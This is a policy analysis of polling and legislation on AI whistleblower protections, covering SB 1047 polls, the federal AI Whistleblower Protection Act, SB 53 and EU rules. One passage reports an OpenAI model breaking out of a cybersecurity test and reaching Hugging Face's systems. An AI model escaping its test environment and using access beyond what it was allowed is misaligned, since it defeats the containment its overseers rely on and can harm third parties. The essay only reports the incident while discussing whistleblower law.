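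AIPI handled another of Anthropic's proposals less carefully. In its release, AIPI reported that 17% agreed with "Anthropic's proposed framework" of holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, while 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards beforehand. But Anthropic's proposal would also have let the state act beforehand against a company that had no safety protocol, broke or lied about its protocol, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

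The split on enforcement was identical to the one on whistleblowers, which suggests that many respondents were simply choosing the stricter rule. They did not do so automatically, though, since only 51% said companies should not be able to redact information from their published protocols, and 25% would have allowed it.

Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, concluded that voters "reject proposed changes" including "narrowing whistleblower protections". The poll supports a weaker conclusion, that most Californians preferred broad protection to narrow when asked to choose between them for people who raise safety concerns at AI companies. Sampling error is too small to change that result, since the margin on the 69% is under five points even after allowing for the design effect. It is unknown how many would have preferred the bill's actual text to Anthropic's if they had seen Anthropic's reasons.

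### How far a description can move the total

Opponents of SB 1047 dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had run or paid for all of them. In *Californians Want Controls on AI*, the journalist Lovely (2024) reports this complaint and accepts that such groups were behind the polls. The wording of AIPI's July question also lends the complaint some support. The question presented arguments for both sides, but the case for the bill included a concrete warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons, while the case against it included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", an insult that would persuade hardly anyone. The question did also mention opponents' fears for innovation, small developers and open-source software.

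The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll with the opposite result. The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters on 9–12 August and found 28% in favour and 46% against. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Respondents read that the law would create a new agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California and take jobs with them. They read no argument in favour, and nothing about catastrophes or whistleblowers.

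A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that its question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But the bill applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million training a model, and few small startups do. Wiener called it the most manipulative "push poll question" he had ever seen. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill thought AIPI's question was "much fairer", but acknowledged that people could dispute its choice of arguments. That seems right, since AIPI's question was tilted but the Chamber's misdescribed the bill.

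Two polls commissioned by the bill's sponsors left out the arguments against it. David Binder Research interviewed 800 likely California voters in May for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The firm's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a bill under which companies would test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if the tests showed that a system could, for example, shut down the power grid, and found 77% in favour. In September, YouGov put almost the same words to 1,136 registered voters nationwide for another sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, whose *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows 78% in favour.

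| Poll (2024) | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | The safety rules, no objections | 77 | not reported |
| AIPI, July | Arguments for and against | 59 | 20 |
| Bold Decision, August | Costs and objections only | 28 | 46 |
| YouGov, September (national) | The safety rules, no objections | 78 | 12 |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | Arguments for and against, jointly written | 62 | 25 |

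Support ranged over 50 points, and wording explains most of the variation. Binder and YouGov got nearly the same result from different populations four months apart because they used nearly the same wording. Answer options matter too. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a press release from the sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, led with the 80% who wanted Newsom to sign the bill. That question had no "not sure" option. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, close to YouGov's 80%.

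This casts doubt on the whistleblower result, even though a lead of 69% to 17% would normally be large enough to hold up despite some clumsy wording. With the Chamber's description, a 40-point lead for the whole bill in AIPI's August poll became an 18-point deficit within a week, and AIPI is the only pollster known to have asked Californians about the whistleblower provisions that summer.

### The poll written with an opponent

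AIPI responded to the criticism by writing a poll with one of the bill's critics, Dean Ball, who was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. AIPI's headline describes him as an "Anti-Bill Economist". He and Colson developed the questions and wording together, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The release does not explain how they settled disagreements. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September, after the legislature had passed the bill, with a stated margin of error of 3.5 points.

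This poll presented a much better argument for the opponents than the July poll did. The opening question listed the bill's main requirements, including safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then said opponents argue that the bill could concentrate power within the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they consider essential for competition and even for safety research. The supporters' argument, about cyberattacks and biological weapons, was roughly the same as in July.

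The result was 62% in favour and 25% against, with majority support among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). The difference from AIPI's own August result, 65% to 25%, is well within sampling error. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, describes the exercise as an "adversarial collaboration", and Lovely offers it in reply to the charge of bias.

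The poll Ball helped word is a good reply to the objection about AIPI's earlier wording, at least for total support. If that wording had been producing the majority, an opponent who helped write the new questions should have been able to shrink it, and he barely did. His involvement could not correct for who joins an online panel, but Carnegie California, part of a foreign-policy think tank with no stake in the bill, later found something similar. Its survey of 1,601 adults in the state in the summer of 2025 found that Californians wanted the government to require safety tests of the most advanced systems, with only a small partisan divide (Carnegie California, 2025). YouGov conducted that survey online as well, so it only partly checks the sample.

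Support softened as respondents heard more about the opposition. When the poll added opponents' arguments that laws should address current harms and that the federal government should handle long-term risks, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When it named prominent people and groups on each side, including Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the figures were 48% and 33%. Supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 15, although these later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the bill.

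Neither the opening question nor any of the findings that AIPI published from the joint poll mentions whistleblowers. Anthropic had made a specific objection to one section of the bill, and Ball and Colson missed an opportunity to put both sides of it to voters in words they both accepted. The August question remained the only one on the subject, and AIPI alone had chosen its wording.

### The veto

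The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to a legal summary by Maria Bustamante. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The sponsors' statement that day, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), still cited the 77% figure from the Binder poll, which had not presented voters with any objections to the bill.

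In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and size, when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He worried that it would give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable penalties. His message does not mention the bill's whistleblower protections (section 22607), contractors, nondisclosure agreements or the polls. The narrower bill that the legislature took up in 2025 kept protections for whistleblowers but removed contractors from them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Removing contractors was half of what Anthropic had asked for.

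## Federal and state whistleblower laws since 2025

Newsom's veto left AI engineers in California with the same protection they had in June 2024. In September 2025, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that also addressed whistleblower protection. In Congress, Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, but it has not left committee.

### What the federal bill would do

The bill reaches well beyond the frontier developers. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and treats almost anyone in business who pays them as an employer. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would have the same duties as OpenAI. The bill protects people who report:

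- a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security.

The last item addresses the complaint in the "right to warn" letter that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity. The worker is protected in all of these cases if her belief is reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong.

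The bill's item on security would fit Leopold Aschenbrenner's case if he is right that OpenAI fired him over his security memo. The bill would not have protected him if he was fired for sharing a document with outside researchers, as OpenAI officially said, because they are not among the recipients it lists. Those recipients are regulators, law enforcement agencies, the attorney general, members and committees of Congress, the worker's supervisors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in official investigations.

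This bill would protect the California engineer whose team skipped a safety test if she told her manager, a federal agency or her senator, but not if she told a reporter. If no federal law required the test, she would also have to reasonably believe that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes also protecting reports that a company has broken its own safety protocols, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as an example. California's SB 1047 would have protected reports of such violations.

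A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. She would have to show only that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, which is easier than showing it was the main reason. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority intact, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs.

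Double pay could be worth much less to AI company workers if courts exclude equity, which makes up much of their pay. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, cite self-reported data showing median pay for Anthropic's engineers of about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Doubling only the cash portion for a year out of work would give an engineer between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what they would have earned anyway. The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets workers reclaim vested shares, but they describe the case law on unvested shares as unsettled and want the bill to name equity explicitly.

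### What happens to the agreements

No contract or company policy could waive the rights in the bill, and an employer could not force a worker into arbitration before she sought relief. Two whistleblower lawyers write in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the bill would override nondisclosure, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements. It would override nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements only for disclosures that the bill protects. A company could not use an NDA to punish an employee for talking to Congress, but it could still hold a former employee to a promise not to criticise it in the press, as far as state law allows.

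So the bill would not have freed Daniel Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI publicly. It might have helped him recover his equity if OpenAI had taken it because he went to a regulator.

The bill also does not forbid companies from writing intimidating agreements. Gitau and colleagues would add a ban on contracts that discourage protected disclosures. They model it on the SEC rule that OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers invoked in 2024. This seems the most useful of their amendments, since the OpenAI agreements worked mainly by deterring people from speaking, and the company never had to enforce them.

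### Arguments for the bill and against it

Grassley's original cosponsors were the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. A fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, joined later, according to the legislative database BillTrack50. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Coons' office, names two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, as sponsors of the House version.

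Coons mainly argues that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or independent researchers do. Grassley wants whistleblowers to keep Congress informed about a fast-changing industry. Supporters who care mostly about national security can point to the provision on theft by foreign entities, which may help explain why the bill attracted senators as different as Hawley and Schatz.

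Luskin also points out that Congress has repeatedly written whistleblower laws for single industries, including nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. She adds that whistleblowers' tips accounted for about 70% of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023. The figure shows how useful insiders can be, though fraud laws pay them a share of the recovery and the AI bill offers no reward.

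The case for protecting people who report lawful dangers became more concrete in 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the escape and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her at all. Under the bill, she would have a good claim if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that the company was not dealing with it properly.

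The bill's supporters worry about that last condition, which is not in the decades-old rule protecting federal employees who report such dangers. Gitau and colleagues argue that it would require a whistleblower to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and would let an employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They may be a little too pessimistic, because a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate would be enough. But reasonable engineers can easily disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, and an engineer deciding whether to report a danger would have no court rulings for guidance.

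The bill also leaves out some people who are well placed to report misconduct, such as staff at outside organisations that test a developer's models without payment. They are neither the developer's employees nor its contractors, so the bill would not protect them against the developer if they reported misleading test results.

The bill's largest omission is protection for disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public if she has already reported the problem and nobody has acted adequately within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The rule would not cover classified information. The proposal resembles the last commitment in the "right to warn" letter, and Joshua Achiam's objection to the letter, that a frightened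 employee could be wrong about the danger and reveal something harmful, applies here too. The bill as written avoids that risk, but it offers much less than the protection for public leaks that 69% of voters supported in AIPI's June 2024 poll.

No AI company appears to have published an objection to the federal bill. Some of Anthropic's 2024 objections to the whistleblower section of SB 1047 would apply more strongly to the federal bill, because it covers contractors at every kind of company and a much wider range of misconduct.

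### SB 53 and the European rules

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, and *SB 53* exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. New York's RAISE Act, the other early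 state law on frontier models, has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

European rules go further on disclosure to the public. From 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also covers breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects people who report to employers or authorities, and those who go public if such reports fail or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025. The voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models also includes whistleblower protections. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have had to comply since August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcement in August 2026.

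### The poll that advocates cited

The National Whistleblower Center (NWC), an advocacy group that helped Grassley draft the federal bill, has used opinion polling to promote it. Smulison's *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a Marist poll for Whistleblower Network News in which 86% of likely voters supported stronger legal protections for federal whistleblowers and 81% thought a stronger law for employees who report corporate fraud should be a priority for Congress. The article, written shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, gives no date for the poll.

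Marist conducted the poll in September 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Likely Voters Demand Congressional Action to Strengthen Corporate Whistleblower Protections* (Schweller, 2020), Marist asked people whether Congress should treat "passing stronger laws that protect employees who report corporate fraud" as an immediate priority, "a priority but not an immediate one", or no priority at all.

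Neither figure measures opinion about AI workers. The 86% concerns government employees, and the 81% concerns people who report fraud, which is already a crime. The hard question about AI is what the law should do for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, and respondents in 2020 had no reason to think about it. The fraud question also did not mention trade secrets or who would receive the disclosure.

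The 81% looks even weaker when urgency is considered. Marist found nearly the same total among all adults, 82%, but only 29% of adults called the law an immediate priority, while 53% thought Congress should pass one eventually, which puts little pressure on Congress to act. Smulison also cites Marist's finding that 44% of likely voters would be more inclined to support a candidate who favoured stronger protections. Saying so is much easier when a question mentions no other issue than letting it decide a vote.

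The poll is still useful evidence of attitudes to whistleblowers in general. On corporate fraud, 87% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans wanted Congress to make the law a priority of some kind. AIPI found a similar pattern in June 2024 (75% and 68%) when it asked about leaks from AI companies. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but some of the support for protecting AI workers probably comes from goodwill towards whistleblowers that predates concern about AI.

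### The bill in December 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) the day Grassley introduced it. By June 2026 the committee had taken no action and only one of its 23 members was a sponsor, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*. No new sponsor had joined for more than eight months.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues therefore considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The amendment had not become law by early December.

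This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number, must gather cosponsors again and restarts in committee.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, a broader AI bill that included whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower protections.

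The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report an AI incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it would not stop an employer from firing someone for doing so. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, calls this omission odd and estimates that restoring the missing protections would take a four-line amendment.

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. By early December it had two competitors. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three without mentioning whistleblowers. The sponsors' announcement of the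 SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency, but not whistleblower protection. Summaries can skip a section of a long bill, so these omissions show only that such protection is not a selling point.

| Federal proposal | Date | Protection for AI whistleblowers |
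|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Yes, its whole purpose |
| Amendment to the defence bill | June 2026 | Yes, nearly identical |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | June 2026 | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | July 2026 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | By December 2026 | Not mentioned in Hashim and colleagues' comparison |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Not mentioned in the same comparison |
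| SAFE AI Act (draft) | December 2026 | Not mentioned there or in the sponsors' announcement |

In October 2026, Trahan joined Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, and Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, in introducing a bill for whistleblowers at companies overseen by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) describes the bill as protecting people who disclose wrongdoing. It would probably cover AI companies, since the agency oversees most commercial businesses, but it might be less useful to a worker warning about a danger that is legal.

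### Why support has not produced a law

Large majorities told pollsters they wanted whistleblower protections, and the federal bill had sponsors in both parties. Congress still passed no law, possibly because few voters care much about the issue. The Marist results fit that explanation, since fewer than a third of adults wanted immediate action even on corporate fraud. So does Congress's behaviour in 2026, when AI became a far more prominent subject but the attention produced bills on testing and licensing models. Obernolte, the lead House sponsor of the whistleblower bill, left its protections out when he introduced the FRONTIER Act that year.

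But low interest cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress regularly passes bills that hardly any voters have heard of. Presumably few voters were demanding the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, yet the House scheduled it for the floor at the end of November 2026, according to the news site Newsroom America. House leaders put it on the suspension calendar, which they use for bills they expect to win two thirds of the vote.

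Industry opposition is harder to judge. LegisLetter lists only one organisation lobbying on the AI bill, the software trade group BSA The Software Alliance, which made eight filings. It does not give the group's position, and the filings alone do not show opposition because lobbyists also file when they want to pass or amend a bill. The history of SB 53 hints that opponents may prefer to narrow such protections quietly. Lawmakers removed contractors from that bill's protections, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024, and restricted which employees qualified. None of this shows that companies blocked the federal bill, though private lobbying would leave little evidence either way.

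The best-supported explanation for the delay is that Grassley does not control the committee handling the bill. He chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill concerns employment and so went to HELP, where he cannot schedule a hearing or a vote. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to HELP's chairman, Louisiana Republican Bill Cassidy, asking him to prioritise the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley. A year later the committee still had not acted, and the sponsors turned to the defence bill as a way around the committee.

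Other labour bills in the same Congress also suggest that committee leaders matter more than the number of supporters. LegisLetter lists six Democratic bills with between 79 and 201 cosponsors that had not moved since the House referred them to committee. Two bills by Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, had got through committee with 23 and 31 cosponsors. A Republican right-to-work bill with 123 cosponsors had not moved either, so belonging to the majority party was not enough. These few House bills are not a proper sample, but they make the whistleblower bill's fate look ordinary. Most bills die in committee, and the whistleblower bill's support was bipartisan but small, with seven sponsors in a Senate of 100.

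Cassidy may have had reasons for not acting on the bill, or he may have had other priorities. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so HELP will have a chairman from the other party. If Coons and Grassley reintroduce the bill and it stalls in the committee again, Republican control of the committee will seem a much weaker explanation, and industry opposition or indifference a stronger one.

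## Polls on the federal bill in 2026

On 10 and 11 June 2026, AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act by name. The bill was still in committee a year after Grassley introduced it. The survey, which used opt-in web panels from the supplier Cint, found 69% in favour, 14% against and 17% not sure. No other known poll has asked about this bill.

### How AIPI described the bill

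The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of its question, which makes it much easier to judge than the institute's two whistleblower questions from 2024. Respondents read that Congress was considering a bipartisan bill from Senators Chuck Grassley (R-IA) and Chris Coons (D-DE). As described, the bill would forbid AI companies to punish employees for telling the government about "potential safety risks or legal violations", and would override restrictive nondisclosure agreements "that currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out". They then read the arguments on each side. Supporters say that often nobody except a company's own staff knows about its safety problems first-hand, and that these workers have too little legal protection at present, while opponents say the bill could lead to costly legal disputes and let employees leak proprietary information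 "under the guise of safety concerns".

The description is roughly right, but it is narrower than the bill in some ways and broader in others. Respondents read only about employees of AI companies who report to the government. The bill would also cover contractors, almost any business that uses AI, and workers who report to a manager. But the phrase "potential safety risks" could mean almost anything, while the bill would protect a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law only if she reasonably believes that it is substantial and specific and that her employer is not dealing with it properly.

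The sentence on nondisclosure agreements is the most misleading part. The bill overrides these agreements only for the disclosures it protects, none of which go to the press or the public. Respondents told that the bill would override agreements that stop people from "speaking out" could easily conclude that it would let employees criticise their companies in public. AIPI also put the claim that many employees are currently silenced in its own description of the bill, where respondents would take it as fact, rather than in the supporters' argument. The claim was a fair description of OpenAI in early 2024, but it is unknown how many people such agreements still bind.

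It is hard to say whether these differences raised or lowered support in the poll. The most important omission is probably that the bill covers contractors. Anthropic objected to covering them when California debated SB 1047, and respondents who shared that objection would not have known from AIPI's question that it applied to this bill.

The question also came after 19 others about AI, several of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons or nuclear attacks. One asked respondents whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed. The AI Policy Institute describes its questionnaire as balanced and free of "advocacy-push items", but that description doesn't fit that question well. People who have just been thinking about catastrophes are probably more willing than usual to protect someone who warns of one.

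In 2023, AIPI paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat a set of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. That suggests AIPI's panels are not unusual, but the comparison cannot reveal problems with the wording or with opt-in panels, since both firms used the same questions and opt-in panels.

### Naming a sponsor from each party

Few respondents can have had an opinion about the bill before they read the question, and people without an opinion tend to look for hints in the wording. Respondents could tell from the word "bipartisan" and the two party labels that the bill was not one party's project. This would tend to raise support in both parties and bring their answers closer together. Republicans might well have been less supportive if the question had named only Coons.

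The next question in the survey described a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before releasing them. It named no sponsor and did not call the bill bipartisan, and 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported it. The sponsors' names are therefore not needed to explain why the parties agreed on the previous question. AIPI had asked almost the same question about testing twice earlier in the year. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), from a January poll in ten closely contested House districts, reports support from 77% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026), from a February poll in eight states with competitive Senate races, reports 74% and 73%. The February poll was large enough that the margin of error on the party gap was only about five points.

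A November 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters, released by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, also found AI to be an unusual issue. Most Democrats and most Republicans chose opposite worries about government regulation of business in general, but majorities of both parties chose the same worry about regulation of AI (*National AI Toplines*, 2025).

Yet the partisan gap in the June poll shifted with the wording. When AIPI described government testing of AI models as something the federal government was already doing with companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported it. When it asked whether government review of new models should be required or voluntary, 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose required. When it offered a choice between a formal safety review and "light-touch oversight", 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. Support for the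 same broad idea therefore ranged from nine points higher among Republicans to twelve points higher among Democrats. Opinions of Donald Trump may be part of the reason, since the first question described something his administration was doing and 94% of Democrats in the sample disapproved of his performance.

In its report on the poll, AIPI describes partisan differences as "negligible", which is true for the whistleblower bill but not for the whole survey. The report gives the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls, but AIPI's own toplines show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation.

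AIPI could have measured the effect of the sponsors' names by removing them for a random half of the sample. It says it ran such split-sample experiments on several topics, but the toplines contain only one version of the whistleblower question.

### Who supported the bill

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) gives the results by group. The table adds a margin of error for each level of support, calculated with the design effect for the whole poll.

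| Group | Interviews | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Margin on support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely voters | 1,006 | 69 | 14 | 17 | ±4 |
| Democrats | 362 | 68 | 16 | 16 | ±7 |
| Republicans | 339 | 70 | 15 | 16 | ±7 |
| Independents and others | 304 | 69 | 10 | 21 | ±7 |
| Aged 18–34 | 215 | 51 | 29 | 21 | ±9 |
| Aged 35–49 | 282 | 68 | 13 | 20 | ±7 |
| Aged 50–64 | 203 | 74 | 12 | 14 | ±8 |
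| Aged 65 and over | 306 | 78 | 6 | 16 | ±6 |
| College graduates | 320 | 78 | 10 | 13 | ±6 |
| Not college graduates | 686 | 64 | 16 | 20 | ±5 |
| Men | 473 | 71 | 14 | 14 | ±6 |
| Women | 533 | 67 | 13 | 20 | ±5 |
| White | 701 | 74 | 10 | 15 | ±4 |
| Black | 185 | 56 | 17 | 27 | ±10 |
| Hispanic | 55 | 47 | 37 | 16 | ±18 |
| Harris voters, 2024 | 394 | 72 | 13 | 15 | ±6 |
| Trump voters, 2024 | 367 | 69 | 13 | 18 | ±6 |
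| Did not vote, or voted for others | 245 | 51 | 20 | 29 | ±9 |

AIPI's stated margin of 4.2 points for the whole sample implies a design effect of about 1.85. The margin on a gap between two groups has to include the error in both:

margin on the gap = 1.96 × √(1.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who support the bill, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers interviewed. The margin for the difference between Democrats and Republicans is 9.3 points. Republicans were two points more supportive in the sample, so among all likely voters they could be anywhere from 11 points more supportive than Democrats to seven points less. The order reverses when people are sorted by their 2024 vote, with Harris voters three points more supportive than Trump voters. The poll gives no reason to think that either party supports the bill more.

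By contrast, the oldest group was 27 points more supportive than the youngest, with a margin of error of 11 points, so the true gap should be between 16 and 38 points. This calculation assumes the same design effect in every group, which cannot be exactly right, but the design effect would have to be about 11 before chance alone could plausibly produce a gap this large.

Even among the youngest voters, more supported the bill than opposed it (51% to 29%). The 51% has a margin of error of nine points, so it is unclear whether most of them support it.

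### Whether the age gap is as large as it looks

The results for young respondents have problems beyond sampling error. Opt-in polls have a poor record with adults under 30, and there are signs that the young people in AIPI's June sample were unusual.

Responses to the question about safety tests can be compared with those of an earlier group. In February, 64% of respondents aged 18 to 34 supported the testing bill and 12% opposed it. In June, 46% supported it and 32% opposed it. Support among people aged 65 and over was 82% in February and 83% in June. The age gap in support therefore grew from 18 points to 37, an increase that sampling error would not easily explain. The February poll included 975 young respondents on this question, and the June poll only 215.

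AIPI may have happened to get an unusual group of young people in June, when 41% of the youngest group were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 57% in February. Young people in the eight states may also differ from young people nationally, or many of them may have changed their minds, but these explanations are less likely.

Careless clicking could explain some of this. If three in ten of June's young respondents had picked answers at random, and the rest had answered as young people did in February, support for the testing bill would have been about 55%, with 18% opposed. The actual figures were further from February's than that, so careless answers are unlikely to explain the whole change, especially since AIPI gives less weight to people who fail attention checks.

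The age groups also differ in race and education. In the June sample, the youngest group was 49% white and 26% college graduates, while the oldest was 90% white and 40% college graduates. White respondents and graduates were both more supportive of the bill. By a rough calculation, these two differences could account for about nine points of the 27-point age gap in support, although some of the apparent effect of race may be due to age.

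Older voters probably support the bill more than younger ones. The February poll found an age gap in the same direction on nearly every proposal it tested. But the 27-point gap is probably an overestimate, and a gap of roughly 13 to 19 points would fit the larger February sample better.

### Very small groups, and people who did not vote

In the crosstabs, 47% of Hispanic voters favour the bill and 37% oppose it, but AIPI interviewed only 55 of them. The margin of error on their support is about 18 points, so the true figure could be from 29% to 65%, and about 20 people account for all the opposition. Hispanic respondents made up about 5% of the interviews and 11% of the weighted sample, so each of them counted roughly double. One or two careless respondents could noticeably change the group's result. AIPI also reports 71% support among 65 people who are Asian American, American Indian or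 chose "other", but that group is too small and too mixed for the figure to mean much.

The 185 interviews with Black voters allow a better comparison. Support among Black voters was 18 points lower than among white voters, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Much of the gap comes from the larger share of Black respondents who were not sure (27%, compared with 15% of white respondents).

College graduates were 14 points more supportive than other voters, with a margin of error of eight points. The four-point gap between men and women was well within its margin of error.

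The last row of the table suggests that support across the whole country may be lower than 69%. People who did not vote in 2024, or who voted for minor candidates, were much less sure about the bill than other respondents, and only 51% supported it. They barely affect the total because AIPI was trying to represent likely voters. Of the people it interviewed, 82% said they had voted in 2024, and weighting raised this to 95%. Roughly a third of eligible Americans did not vote that year. If they all answered as this group did, support among everyone eligible to vote would be about 64%. That may still be a little high, since non-voters who pass a pollster's test for likely voters are presumably more interested in politics than most non-voters.

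### Party gaps since 2020

Democrats' lead over Republicans on protecting whistleblowers seems to have disappeared since Marist's 2020 poll on corporate fraud.

| Poll | What the law would protect | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marist, September 2020 | Reports of corporate fraud | 87 | 74 | D +13 |
| AIPI, June 2024 | Leaks to the public about AI safety | 75 | 68 | D +7 |
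| AIPI, June 2026 | Reports to the government about AI | 68 | 70 | R +2 |

This is weak evidence that the parties have converged. The margin of error on the gap between them was nearly 11 points in AIPI's 2024 poll and nine points in the 2026 poll. The gap changed by only nine points between the polls, and the margin of error on that change is about 14 points. The fall in Democratic support, from 75% to 68%, is also within sampling error.

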